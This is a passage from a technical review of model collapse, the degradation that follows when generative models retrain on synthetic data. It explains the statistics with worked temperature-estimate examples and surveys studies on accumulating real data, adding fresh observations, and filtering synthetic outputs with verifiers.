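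Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that an earlier version of Shumailov's paper defined collapse as the loss of rare cases or the blending of different kinds of case, and that the result fits neither definition. The error also did not grow without limit, since perplexity rose at first, then fell a little and levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues think the experiment shows collapse only in the sense that the models began to produce things absent from real data.

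Real text supplied the opening of every continuation, so the loop was not completely closed. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, whereas the theory assumes text is sampled at random from the model's distribution. Some of the shift towards likely text may therefore come from the search method. The researchers tested whether repeated phrases explained the decline by penalising repetition, but the decline got worse and the perplexity doubled.

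They found the same narrowing in two simpler kinds of model. One was the variational autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. They trained it on handwritten digits. The other was the Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a sum of several bell curves. How fast these models collapsed, and whether they collapsed completely, depended on the problem.

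Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models from scratch in each generation, on faces and on handwritten digits. They define "going MAD", for Model Autophagy Disorder, as a growing expected distance between the model's distribution and the real one. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that could pass for real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the model's output covers. Precision and recall both fell in a closed loop with fair sampling. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

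Developers often prefer typical outputs because they look better. When Alemohammad and colleagues sampled this way, precision improved but recall fell even faster. The digits stayed realistic, but the model eventually produced almost the same ten images repeatedly.

Suppose each generation samples from its bell curve with only 70% of the curve's variance. After ten generations, the expected variance is below 3% of the original, but the mean is still almost right. The steps of its random walk shrink along with the variance, so with M = 1,000 the typical error that the loop adds to the mean never exceeds about 0.05σ.

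Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize these experiments for removing the real data after training a model. In practice, real data stay available alongside the synthetic data, so the error need not grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare cases.

### Drift towards random output

A loop can also end in too much variety. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, studied the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. At temperature T, the probability θᵢ of output i becomes

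θᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ θⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a sampling temperature of 2, it produces them 67% and 33% of the time. If the next model learns these shares and samples at the same temperature, they become 59% and 41%, and both keep moving toward 50% with each new model. At a temperature of 0.5, the first answer's share rises to 94% and then to over 99%.

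Marchi and colleagues prove that the same happens, more slowly, when outputs are added to the original data instead of replacing them. Above a temperature of 1, the model eventually almost stops producing some outputs and produces the rest about equally often. Below 1, it usually converges on a single output. At exactly 1, the expected probabilities stay constant, as they did for hail, although small training errors can still make the model drift. The only remedy in their analysis is to add enough outside data in every round.

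The proof assumes that the model can reproduce its training distribution almost exactly, and the paper includes no experiments. But it shows that collapse, meaning shrinking variance, is only one possible outcome. At a high temperature, the variance of the output can grow while all the information in the data about frequencies is lost.

### Loops through labels and between models

Sometimes the inputs stay real and only the labels come from a model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied how this affects variable screening, in which researchers discard most of the measured variables before fitting a final model. Each generation labels the examples for the next. In their theoretical model, each generation has fewer examples than variables, so it recovers only part of the original signal. If the variables are independent and each generation has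 half as many examples as variables, it passes on half the signal on average, so about a thousandth remains after ten generations.

Zhang and Chen tested this on gene-expression data with 71 observations and 4,088 variables. Over the generations, three screening methods moved away from the variables they had chosen with real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real labels, because the screening had already discarded useful variables. Zhang and Chen call this screening collapse, and it means that real data added late in the process may not repair the damage.

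Models may also train on one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network whose arrows show training data flowing from one model to another. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to the error the same method would have with the same amount of real data. For linear regression and a broad class of similar methods, they prove which models collapse. A group of models collapses if no path leads to it from real data or from a model that never retrains. Every model that learns from such a group, directly or through other models, also collapses.

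A large share of real data does not prevent this. Suppose a model estimates the average temperature from 900 real readings and 100 readings generated by a model in an ungrounded loop, whose error has reached a variance of σ². A tenth of that error enters the estimate and adds 0.01σ² to its variance. That is ten times the σ²/1,000 variance of an estimate from 1,000 real readings, and it keeps growing as the other model drifts. By the same theorem, a model trained only on synthetic data can stay sound if the models that generate the data have stable sources.

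A single link between models can determine whether they collapse. In one example, a model that never retrains supplies training data to four others, and none of them collapses. If that model starts to learn from one of the four, all five collapse, even though one of them still receives real data. A model that never retrains keeps whatever errors it had at the start, but it still counts as a stable source in the theorem. Avoiding collapse in this sense therefore means only that the error stays within limits.

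In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) train each model on its own real data and on output from the others. They prove that a network near a resting point returns to it if the models rely little enough on synthetic data. The guarantee fails if an error can grow as it passes around a cycle of models. Their tests on artificial data and small photographs agreed with the theory. They also found that exchanging data makes the models more alike.

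This kind of stability is compatible with lasting error. Suppose two models estimate the average temperature of two towns, where the true values are 10 and 20 °C. Each model gives equal weight to its own town's readings and to the other model's output. The estimates settle where

a = (10 + b) / 2 and b = (20 + a) / 2,

which gives about 13.3 and 16.7 °C. Both models have unlimited real data and neither drifts any further, but each remains 3.3 degrees wrong about its own town.

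### Losing variety and losing truth

The loop that estimated only an average temperature kept the same spread σ throughout, so its forecasts for individual days stayed as varied as real weather. A measure of variance would never have detected that the average of those forecasts was moving away from the truth.

Measures of variety can improve as a model gets worse. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and each new model learns that share from 1,000 reports generated by the previous model. After 100 generations, the typical error is about 14 percentage points. A model whose estimate has risen to 44% still predicts both wet and dry days, and its output is more varied than the actual weather.

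On a question with one right answer, by contrast, losing variety may do no harm. If 60% of the first model's answers are right, a loop with fair sampling eventually settles on one answer, which has a 60% chance of being right. At a low temperature, the loop will most likely settle on whichever answer was most common at the start. This helps it reach the right answer when errors are scattered, but not when most sources share the same error, as with the distance between the two towns. In either case the final model gives the same answer every time, and the only way to check that answer is by measuring the road.

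## How much real data keeps a model near the truth

When developers train a new model on an earlier model's output, they can also keep the original observations in the training data and can add new ones. Either step can stop the error from growing, but stopping the growth takes far less real data than making the model accurate.

### Keeping all past data

In the replacement loop, each generation estimated the average temperature from M readings that the previous one had generated, and the error variance reached tσ²/M after t generations. If every generation keeps all earlier readings instead, the pool starts with M real readings. Each generation averages the whole pool, generates M readings around that average and adds them to the pool.

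When batch k arrives, it makes up 1/k of the pool. Its average differs from the current estimate only by chance, with variance σ²/M. It therefore moves the estimate by 1/k of that difference, which adds σ²/(Mk²) to the error variance. The total is

(σ²/M) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < (π²/6) × σ²/M ≈ 1.64 σ²/M.

With M = 1,000 and σ = 5 degrees, the first estimate has a typical error of 0.16 degrees, and the typical error never rises above 0.20 in later estimates. This holds even after 1,000 generations, when only one reading in 1,000 in the accumulated pool is real. In the replacement loop, the typical error reaches 5 degrees after the same number of generations.

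Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same bound for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. They also considered a loop that discards its old data but generates enough new data each time to match the size of the accumulated pool. Its error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, roughly the logarithm of t. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the original with simple replacement, 5.2 times with the larger synthetic sets and 1.6 times with accumulation.

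A replacement loop could match the bound if the synthetic set grew with the square of the generation number, but generation 100 would then need 10,000 times the original sample. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, the samples must grow even faster if the estimation method is biased.

Accumulation limits the damage from synthetic readings but adds no knowledge of the temperature. After 1,000 generations, the pool of a million readings is only as informative as about 600 real ones. Amin, Bie and colleagues point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) that someone who used only the first batch would do better.

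The bound also allows large errors in rare cases, relative to their true share. Hail, with a true share of 0.001, may be missing from the first 1,000 reports, in which case no later synthetic batch can supply it. If the first 1,000 do include a hail report, it stays in the pool and hail can't vanish, but its share can still drift. Over all such loops, the typical long-run error in hail's share is about 0.0013, more than its true share.

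### Experiments on replacing and accumulating

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
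|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacing the data with a larger synthetic set each time gave the first model a loss of 2.18, so the size of the training set explains only part of the difference.

The small improvement under accumulation probably comes from longer training. Each model made one pass through its data, and by the fourth generation the accumulated pool was four times its original size. In a run with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but three passes through the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the loss measures how well a model fits their output.

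Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. Its loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. For a model that generates faces, accumulation only slowed the rise in error. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The model could still represent these details, since it accurately reconstructed glasses and hats from photographs of people wearing them.

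Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. In one, the model estimates both the average and the spread of a bell curve. With accumulated batches of n observations, its expected variance in the long run is

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

Accumulation preserves 84% of the true variance for n = 10 and 99.8% for n = 1,000, whereas replacement drives it to zero. In another setting, Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. Over ten generations, the loss on real examples rose with replacement but not with accumulation.

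Training on a growing pool also takes more and more computing power, so Kazdan and colleagues tested a third rule, in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. In five settings, including training language models on TinyStories, the loss ended up between those of the other two rules and usually levelled off. In the average-temperature example, the error variance rises to about 2.9σ²/M under this rule, compared with 1.64σ²/M when each model uses the whole pool.

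### Adding new observations

Someone could also keep reading the thermometer. Suppose each generation averages M readings from the previous model with m new real ones and then discards both. The old error shrinks by a factor of M/(M + m), and the M + m readings add new noise with variance σ²/(M + m). In the long run, the error variance v satisfies

v = (M/(M + m))² v + σ²/(M + m),

which gives

v = σ²(M + m) / (m(2M + m)).

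When M is much larger than m, this is close to σ²/(2m). The table uses M = 1,000 and σ = 5 degrees.

| New real readings per generation | Share of training data | Typical long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.5 degrees |
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 degrees |
| 100 | 9% | 0.36 degrees |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.13 degrees |

The number of real readings mostly determines the final accuracy. With 100 real readings per generation, raising the number of synthetic readings from 1,000 to a million cuts the real share to 0.01% but leaves the typical error at about 0.35 degrees. The real share determines how fast the loop recovers from a mistake. An error halves in about seven generations with 1,000 synthetic readings, and in nearly 7,000 generations with a million.

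This loop wastes most of its real data because it keeps only its latest estimate and discards the readings used to make it. After 100 generations with 100 real readings each, a plain average of all 10,000 readings would have a typical error of 0.05 degrees, about a seventh of the loop's.

Reusing the same m real readings in every generation is worse than collecting new ones. The estimate then fluctuates around the average of those m readings, and the error variance is between σ²/m and 1.5σ²/m, depending on how much synthetic data the loop adds. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) studied a simple statistical model of language and likewise found that mixing in real data works only if the amount of synthetic data is chosen carefully.

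Combining the two remedies is better than either. In the main setting that Amin and colleagues analysed, every round adds data of which a share α is synthetic, and the learner averages everything collected so far without knowing which examples are real. If α is at most one half, the error variance falls in proportion to 1/t, as it would with purely real data, though with a larger constant. Above one half, it falls as

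1 / t^(2(1 − α)).

Halving the typical error takes four times as many rounds at α = 0.5 and about 1,000 times as many at α = 0.9. At α = 1, the error stops falling, and the formula gives the π²/6 bound again. Amin and colleagues also prove that giving extra weight to the first round, whose data is entirely real, reduces the error when α is close to 1.

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples, and found that both the number of real examples and their share of the mixture affected the loss. The number alone explained 59% of the variation in loss and the share 34%. When there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones helped. When there were more real examples, synthetic ones almost always hurt, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the real ones.

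### One real observation per generation

The 0.1% row of the table is relevant to *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a study of how little outside data can prevent collapse. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced the study's publication in *Physical Review Letters* and reported that a single data point from the outside world was enough.

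The study covers exponential families, a large class of statistical models in which the probability of an observation s is

f(s | θ) = exp(Σₐ θₐ φₐ(s)) / Z(θ).

Each φₐ is a numerical feature of the observation, each θₐ is an adjustable weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bell curves, the Poisson distribution of counts, and models of category shares all have this form.

The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the training data most probable. In an exponential family, this makes the model's expected value of each feature equal to that feature's average in the data. If φ̄ₜ is the average in generation t, the next sample therefore satisfies

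E[φ̄ₜ₊₁ | φ̄ₜ] = φ̄ₜ.

This is the same martingale property that hail's share had, but it now holds for every feature of every model in the class. A martingale that stays within fixed limits must eventually settle, and it can do so only where new samples no longer vary. Jangjoo and colleagues give the example of a row of tiny magnets that each point up or down independently. In a closed loop, the model ends up predicting that all of them point the same way.

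The researchers then add m observations from an outside source q to each generation's M samples. For large M, the weights keep fluctuating, and how often they take each value follows the distribution

p(θ) ∝ exp(−2m D(q‖θ)),

where D(q‖θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source. The loop avoids collapse if this expression has a finite total. M does not appear in it, so in these cases even one outside observation per generation prevents collapse however many synthetic ones accompany it. In ordinary statistics, the effect of one observation among ever more others would vanish. In a loop it persists because the outside observations pull in the same direction generation after generation, while the sampling errors are random.

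For the average temperature μ, the divergence is (θ − μ)²/(2σ²), so the formula gives a bell curve around μ with variance σ²/(2m), the same limit as in the table. With m = 1, the typical error is about 0.7σ, or 3.5 degrees, the same as from averaging two thermometer readings without the model. In about one generation in six, the estimate is off by more than 5 degrees.

"One data point" here means a new one in every generation. If the loop keeps reusing the same reading, its estimates fluctuate around that reading with a typical error of about 1.2σ, or 6 degrees, which is worse than using the reading alone.

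The estimate can be badly wrong most of the time without collapsing. Jangjoo and colleagues show this for counts, such as the number of storms in a day. Suppose the true average is 0.1 storms a day, and each generation gets one real day of data and a large synthetic sample. The estimate averages 0.1 over many generations, but it is below 0.01 about half the time.

King's College London also says in its announcement that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". In the preprint, Jangjoo and colleagues say more cautiously that this depends on the model and the outside source. The university mentions similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the group hopes to test larger networks. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that modern networks, which have very many parameters, work under conditions quite different from those their theory assumes.

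The same mathematics shows that a loop can remain stable with no outside data. If the developer builds in a prior p₀(θ), the long-run distribution can be proportional to p₀(θ)² even when m is zero. For the temperature, a bell-shaped prior centred on 15 degrees would prevent collapse but keep the estimate near 15, the developer's guess, even if the true average were 10.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

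Sampling noise was the only source of error in these loops, so the synthetic readings were right on average whenever the model was. A generator with a lasting bias causes a different problem. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed linear regression on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones whose labels follow a slightly different rule. With many more examples than input variables, the mixture adds roughly

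p₂² tr Δ

to the squared error on real data. Here p₂ is the synthetic share, and tr Δ is the expected squared difference between the two rules, added up over all the inputs. The number of examples does not appear, so collecting more of the same mixture cannot remove this error.

If 1% of a set of temperature readings come from a generator that is always two degrees too warm, the average is 0.02 degrees too high, however many readings there are. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, sampling noise is larger than this bias until there are about 62,500 readings, and after that more data help very little. If 10% of the readings come from the generator, the bias is 0.2 degrees and exceeds the sampling noise after about 625 readings.

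Dohmatob and colleagues define strong model collapse as the point where larger training sets stop improving performance, and they give 1% as an example of a share of synthetic data that can cause it. *Context Collapse* quotes 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, since any fixed share of biased data leaves some error. A model that has "collapsed" in this sense might still be off by only a fiftieth of a degree.

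The result is therefore compatible with the π²/6 bound. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a loop as safe if its error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues count it as collapsed if adding more data no longer helps. Adding more data also no longer helps with the accumulated temperature pool.

Giving the synthetic examples less weight only makes p₂ smaller, so it does not solve the problem unless their weight goes to zero. In this theory, poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, until they have about as many parameters as there are training examples. Beyond that point, making a model larger may reduce the harm but does not eliminate it. Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with GPT-2 and small image networks support the theory.

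The π²/6 bound also concerns a simple kind of estimate. Barzilai and Shamir studied accumulation in a more general setting in 2025, but their main result requires the samples to grow with the number of generations, according to Amin and colleagues.

Amin and colleagues found another limit for classification, where a model sorts cases into two groups. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose one kind of case is so rare that the first sample contains none, and the model guesses its label wrongly. In every later round, a share α of the labels comes from the latest model and the rest are true. The learner keeps all the labels but cannot tell which ones came from a model.

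As long as wrong labels for the rare case outnumber right ones, the method produces more wrong labels. If α is above one half, the wrong labels stay ahead forever with a probability of at least 2α − 1. At α = 0.9, a wrong first guess has at least an 80% chance of becoming permanent, even though true labels keep arriving. The guaranteed effect on average accuracy is tiny because the example depends on a case that occurs about once per sample, so an error confined to rare cases would be hard to see in an overall score.

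Other methods do learn the truth in this setting for any α below 1. One compares each new label with the prediction of the model that was in use when the label arrived. If the two differ, the label must have come from the truth. The error of a learner that uses these disagreements can shrink roughly as 1/√t. The method needs the previous model's predictions, the value of α and true labels free of mistakes, since a disagreement in human text might equally come from a typing error.

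### Synthetic data in practice

Developers also use synthetic data on purpose, but rarely by sampling freely from the previous model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text, both generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. One was web pages rewritten in clear prose or as questions and answers. The other was new textbook chapters on topics sampled from the web.

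Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on the original web text. Models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at large data budgets. Models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse than those trained on web text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on one-third textbooks overtook its web-only counterpart after about 20 billion tokens, but one trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

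One explanation, which the study did not test, is that a rewritten page still contains what its human author reported, while a textbook chapter written from a topic depends on what the generator learned in training. The study's web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages. Kang and colleagues measured loss on other collections of text, which would not show whether the generator had introduced false statements. They cite a report on Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on textbook-style data, that describes limited factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination.

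Larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well in these experiments. A larger generator did not reliably produce better training data than one with about 8 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed because the textbook mixtures followed the pattern the theory predicts and the rewritten pages did not. The experiments covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so they cannot show how errors build up over generations.

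Developers have less control over machine-written text they collect by accident. Kazdan and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day in February 2024. At that rate, OpenAI would take about four months to generate as many words as there are in Llama 3's 15-trillion-token training set. But the figure includes unpublished answers, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the web is machine-written.

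Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, assume that every large web collection contains an unknown amount of machine-written text, and propose a way to screen for it before training. Their score measures how far a collection departs from text written before chatbots were common. It combines the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences and the variation in how predictable the text is to three small language models. A simple cut-off flagged four times as many clean collections as intended, but a more careful calibration largely fixed this.

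Models fine-tuned on contaminated text also showed no loss of accuracy that could be attributed to the contamination. This was a small test with text from a single generation of models, so it is weak evidence about repeated training. Removing more text than was actually synthetic risked making the results worse.

The evidence on models in commercial use is mostly indirect. In October 2025, Kang and colleagues wrote that catastrophic failures were not yet widespread and that large-scale evidence from practical training was limited. King's College London suggests that preventing collapse could avert a growing number of hallucinations. But a chatbot's false statement does not by itself show collapse, since Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can invent birthdays even after training only on correct human text. To attribute a decline in quality to synthetic data, researchers would need to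 compare models that differ only in how much synthetic data they trained on.

### The dispute over realism

Researchers who consider collapse unlikely point out that old data stay available, people keep writing, and developers filter their data heavily. Kazdan and colleagues think the most realistic assumption is that synthetic text from many models accumulates alongside a continuing supply of new real data. They regard their own experiments as pessimistic because the experiments add no new real data and filter nothing.

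*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) is much more pessimistic, and argues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible. The first claim is right if collapse means that more data stop helping. The second is true of a loop that has lost hail and gets no new reports, but not of the temperature loop with fresh readings, where any error shrinks by a fixed fraction in each generation. Recovery may still be slow if real data make up a very small share.

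The basic version of accumulation doesn't require developers to know which data are real, because it keeps everything in the pool and weights it equally. Myakala and colleagues object that accumulation does require this knowledge, and it does if developers want to give real data more weight or count their new observations. A page published this year would count towards m if it contained a new measurement, but not if it restated an old one in a model's words.

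The optimists' strongest results also assume that the facts stay the same. An archive of old observations protects a model against drift in what it has already learned, but it has no information about later changes. If the true average temperature rises by one degree after the first batch, the estimate from a loop that only accumulates its own output will stay about one degree too low. With 100 new readings for every 1,000 synthetic ones, the gap halves about every seven generations.

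## External checks on synthetic data

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, trained only on games it played against itself. All its data were synthetic, yet it became stronger than the best human players. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had done the same at Go alone. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery through AI, cites AlphaGo Zero as an example of superhuman performance from pure self-play.

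AlphaZero's training loop did not decay, because the program chose the moves but the rules of chess determined who won. For each position, the network predicted the result of the game, and training moved the prediction towards the actual result, counted as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A network that rated lost positions as winning would have had a large error however confident it was. The results therefore provided grounding feedback about which positions win. This is also consistent with the data-processing inequality. The rules determine the result of every position under best play, so the program had that information from the start and lacked only a practical way to compute it.

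AlphaZero would have learned just as well from a faulty rule. If a programmer had counted stalemate as a win, it would have become an expert at that version of the game, and nothing in its training would have revealed the error.

Developers typically generate examples with a model, check each one with a verifier, and train the next model on those that pass. (Reinforcement learning with checked answers uses the verifier's results as rewards instead.) Few verifiers outside games and mathematics are exact, so what the model learns depends on the kinds of errors the verifier makes.

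### What a biased verifier does to an estimate

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked this out for linear regression with inputs x and an outcome y. A centre θ_c and a radius r describe the verifier. It accepts an example if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and the true weights θ*, and its selectivity depends on r, since a smaller r rejects more. The model never receives θ_c or r, only examples that passed.

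When the model is estimating a single unknown number, the verifier accepts only readings inside a fixed window. Suppose the true value is 1.0, readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, and the window is centred on 1.2. The model starts with an estimate of 0.5, generates readings around it, and takes the average of the accepted ones as its next estimate. If each round has enough readings that random error is negligible, the estimates are as follows.

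| Round | Verifier accepts 0.2 to 2.2 | Verifier accepts −0.8 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

Both estimates move toward the true value of 1.0, pass it and settle at 1.2. The stricter verifier, which has the narrower window, only makes this happen faster. Near the centre, each round closes about 71% of the remaining distance with the narrow window and 23% with the wide one. Even a model that started at the true value would move to 1.14 after one round of strict checking.

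Yi and colleagues prove the same for regression with p weights. After k rounds,

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ,

where ρ is a constant below 1, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, nⱼ is the number of accepted examples per weight in round j, and the sum runs over the rounds so far. The first term shrinks every round, and the second vanishes if the accepted samples keep growing. The true weights affect this bound only through the starting estimate θ₀, whose influence fades. Without a verifier, larger samples can only limit the drift.

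A verifier that checks only one side has no centre. If it rejects readings that are too high and accepts every low one, the accepted readings are always lower on average than the model's output. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate then reaches ever lower values without limit.

Whether one round of checking helps depends on how good the model already was. For the single number, the expected squared error after one round, divided by σ², is roughly

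m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀,

where n₀ is the number of real readings behind the first estimate and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The filter would shift a model that was exactly right by m₁ standard deviations, and m₂ is the share of the variance that survives the filter. (The correction m₃ measures how lopsided the accepted readings are.) Before the round, the same quantity is 1/n₀.

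With the narrow window, m₁ is 0.14 and m₂ is 0.29. A model that averaged 25 real readings starts with a typical error of 0.20, which one round reduces to about 0.15. A model that averaged 100 starts at 0.10, and the same verifier raises its error to about 0.15. The break-even point is about 45 real readings.

Stricter checking is not always better, even with an unbiased verifier. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied an oracle verifier, which measures each answer's error exactly and accepts those within a threshold. When training updated only some of the model's weights, tightening the threshold first lowered the error and then raised it, partly because fewer examples passed. They also found that some randomness in the generated answers can help, since a verifier can only select from what the model produces. Suppose the truth is 1.0,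 the model estimates 0.5 and the oracle accepts anything from 0.75 to 1.25. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, about 17% pass, averaging 0.99. If the standard deviation is 0.1, only 0.6% pass, averaging 0.78.

Sheen and Zhou also point out that Yi and colleagues' theory uses inputs along fixed perpendicular directions, which splits the regression into separate problems of estimating a single number, like this one. But Yi and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulations with random inputs.

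### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on image generation. They trained a variational autoencoder on 500 images from MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a separate network, the verifier, to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic and retrained the autoencoder on them.

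The Fréchet Inception Distance compares statistical features of generated and real images, and a lower score means a closer match. With a verifier that had seen all 60,000 real images, the best model scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for an autoencoder trained directly on those images. Without a verifier, the digits degraded severely. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and with the weakest, the model got worse again.

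Through the verifier's choices, the autoencoder thus learned from real images it had not been trained on. Each choice carries little information. A filter that keeps 10% of its candidates transmits at most 0.47 bits per candidate (the entropy of a 10/90 split), but it can judge as many candidates as the model generates. When the autoencoder had trained on all 60,000 images, the verifier still prevented the decline but brought no improvement.

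Another measure, the negative evidence lower bound, showed the reversal that the theory predicts. It is an upper limit on the code length of real test images under the model. In runs of 50 rounds, it improved until about rounds 10 to 15, then worsened to about 111, compared with 92 for the autoencoder trained on all the real images. The generated digits kept getting sharper even as this measure worsened. The verifier scored realism but not variety, so it tended to reject the kinds of digit that were harder to generate.

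For text, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of the training set of XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model then summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while without the filter they fluctuated around the starting score.

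This is weaker evidence than the result on digits, because the researchers used word overlap both to select the summaries and to score the results. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get the one important fact wrong. Still, the gain clearly came from the filter's access to more human summaries. It used those for the whole training set, while the model had trained on only an eighth of them.

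### How good a check has to be

A model often generates better answers than the ones it rates highest. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answers were correct to within 1% for 20.2% of new matrices. When it generated 50 answers for each matrix, the one it rated most probable was correct for 19.2% of matrices, but at least one of the 50 was correct for 60.4%.

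Feng and colleagues found that a new model trained on another model's unselected output was worse than the original, and more of the same data did not help. Using a verifier to select outputs could make the new model better than the original, even when the verifier was imperfect. Ranking answers is often much easier than producing them. For example, anyone can partly check a matrix's eigenvalues by adding them up, because their sum must equal the sum of its diagonal entries.

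Their theory gives a threshold for how good the check must be. It covers questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a right label, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Wrong labels outnumber right ones in the selected data when pψ is greater than (1 − p)φ, which is the same as p being greater than

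p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a model trained on synthetic data matches the best possible classifier if the share of wrong labels before checking is below a threshold, and gives the opposite answer everywhere if it is above. Without a check, right and wrong labels are kept at the same rate, and the threshold is 50%. A weak verifier that keeps 60% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 60%.

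Weak checks can also combine into a stronger one. If ten such verifiers err independently and a label must pass all of them, p* rises to 98%, although only 0.6% of the correct labels pass. If nine of them copy the tenth, p* stays at 60%, just as copied witness reports added nothing to the probability of frost.

Yi and colleagues object that this theory treats wrong labels as random noise, whereas a real generator's errors have structure. The objection matters most when the generator and the verifier share a source. Suppose both learned from the station with the broken thermometer. The verifier might then keep 90% of the wrong values and 30% of the right ones for that station. The threshold would be a 25% error rate, so a generator that is wrong 30% of the time there would produce a model that is wrong every time.

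Feng and colleagues found a related effect in news summarisation. When Llama-2 wrote the summaries, using the stronger Llama-3 to select among them gave worse results than using Llama-2 itself. Being better at the task evidently does not make a model better at detecting a particular generator's mistakes.

Weak supervision can also come from labels. According to Yi and colleagues, Amin and co-authors studied in 2025 how an outside labeller helps a loop that is assumed to have a reliable quality filter already. This assumption makes the case easier than it sounds, because the filter removes many of a weak labeller's mistakes. Sheen and Zhou cite work by Feng's and Amin's groups as evidence that a verified subset of synthetic data can, in some settings, beat the full human-written data set.

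### Selection by preference and by local standards

Sometimes people select the model outputs they like, and no one checks whether those outputs are right. In 2024, Ferbach and colleagues analysed what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on outputs selected this way. According to Yi and colleagues, they found that the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward and loses its diversity.

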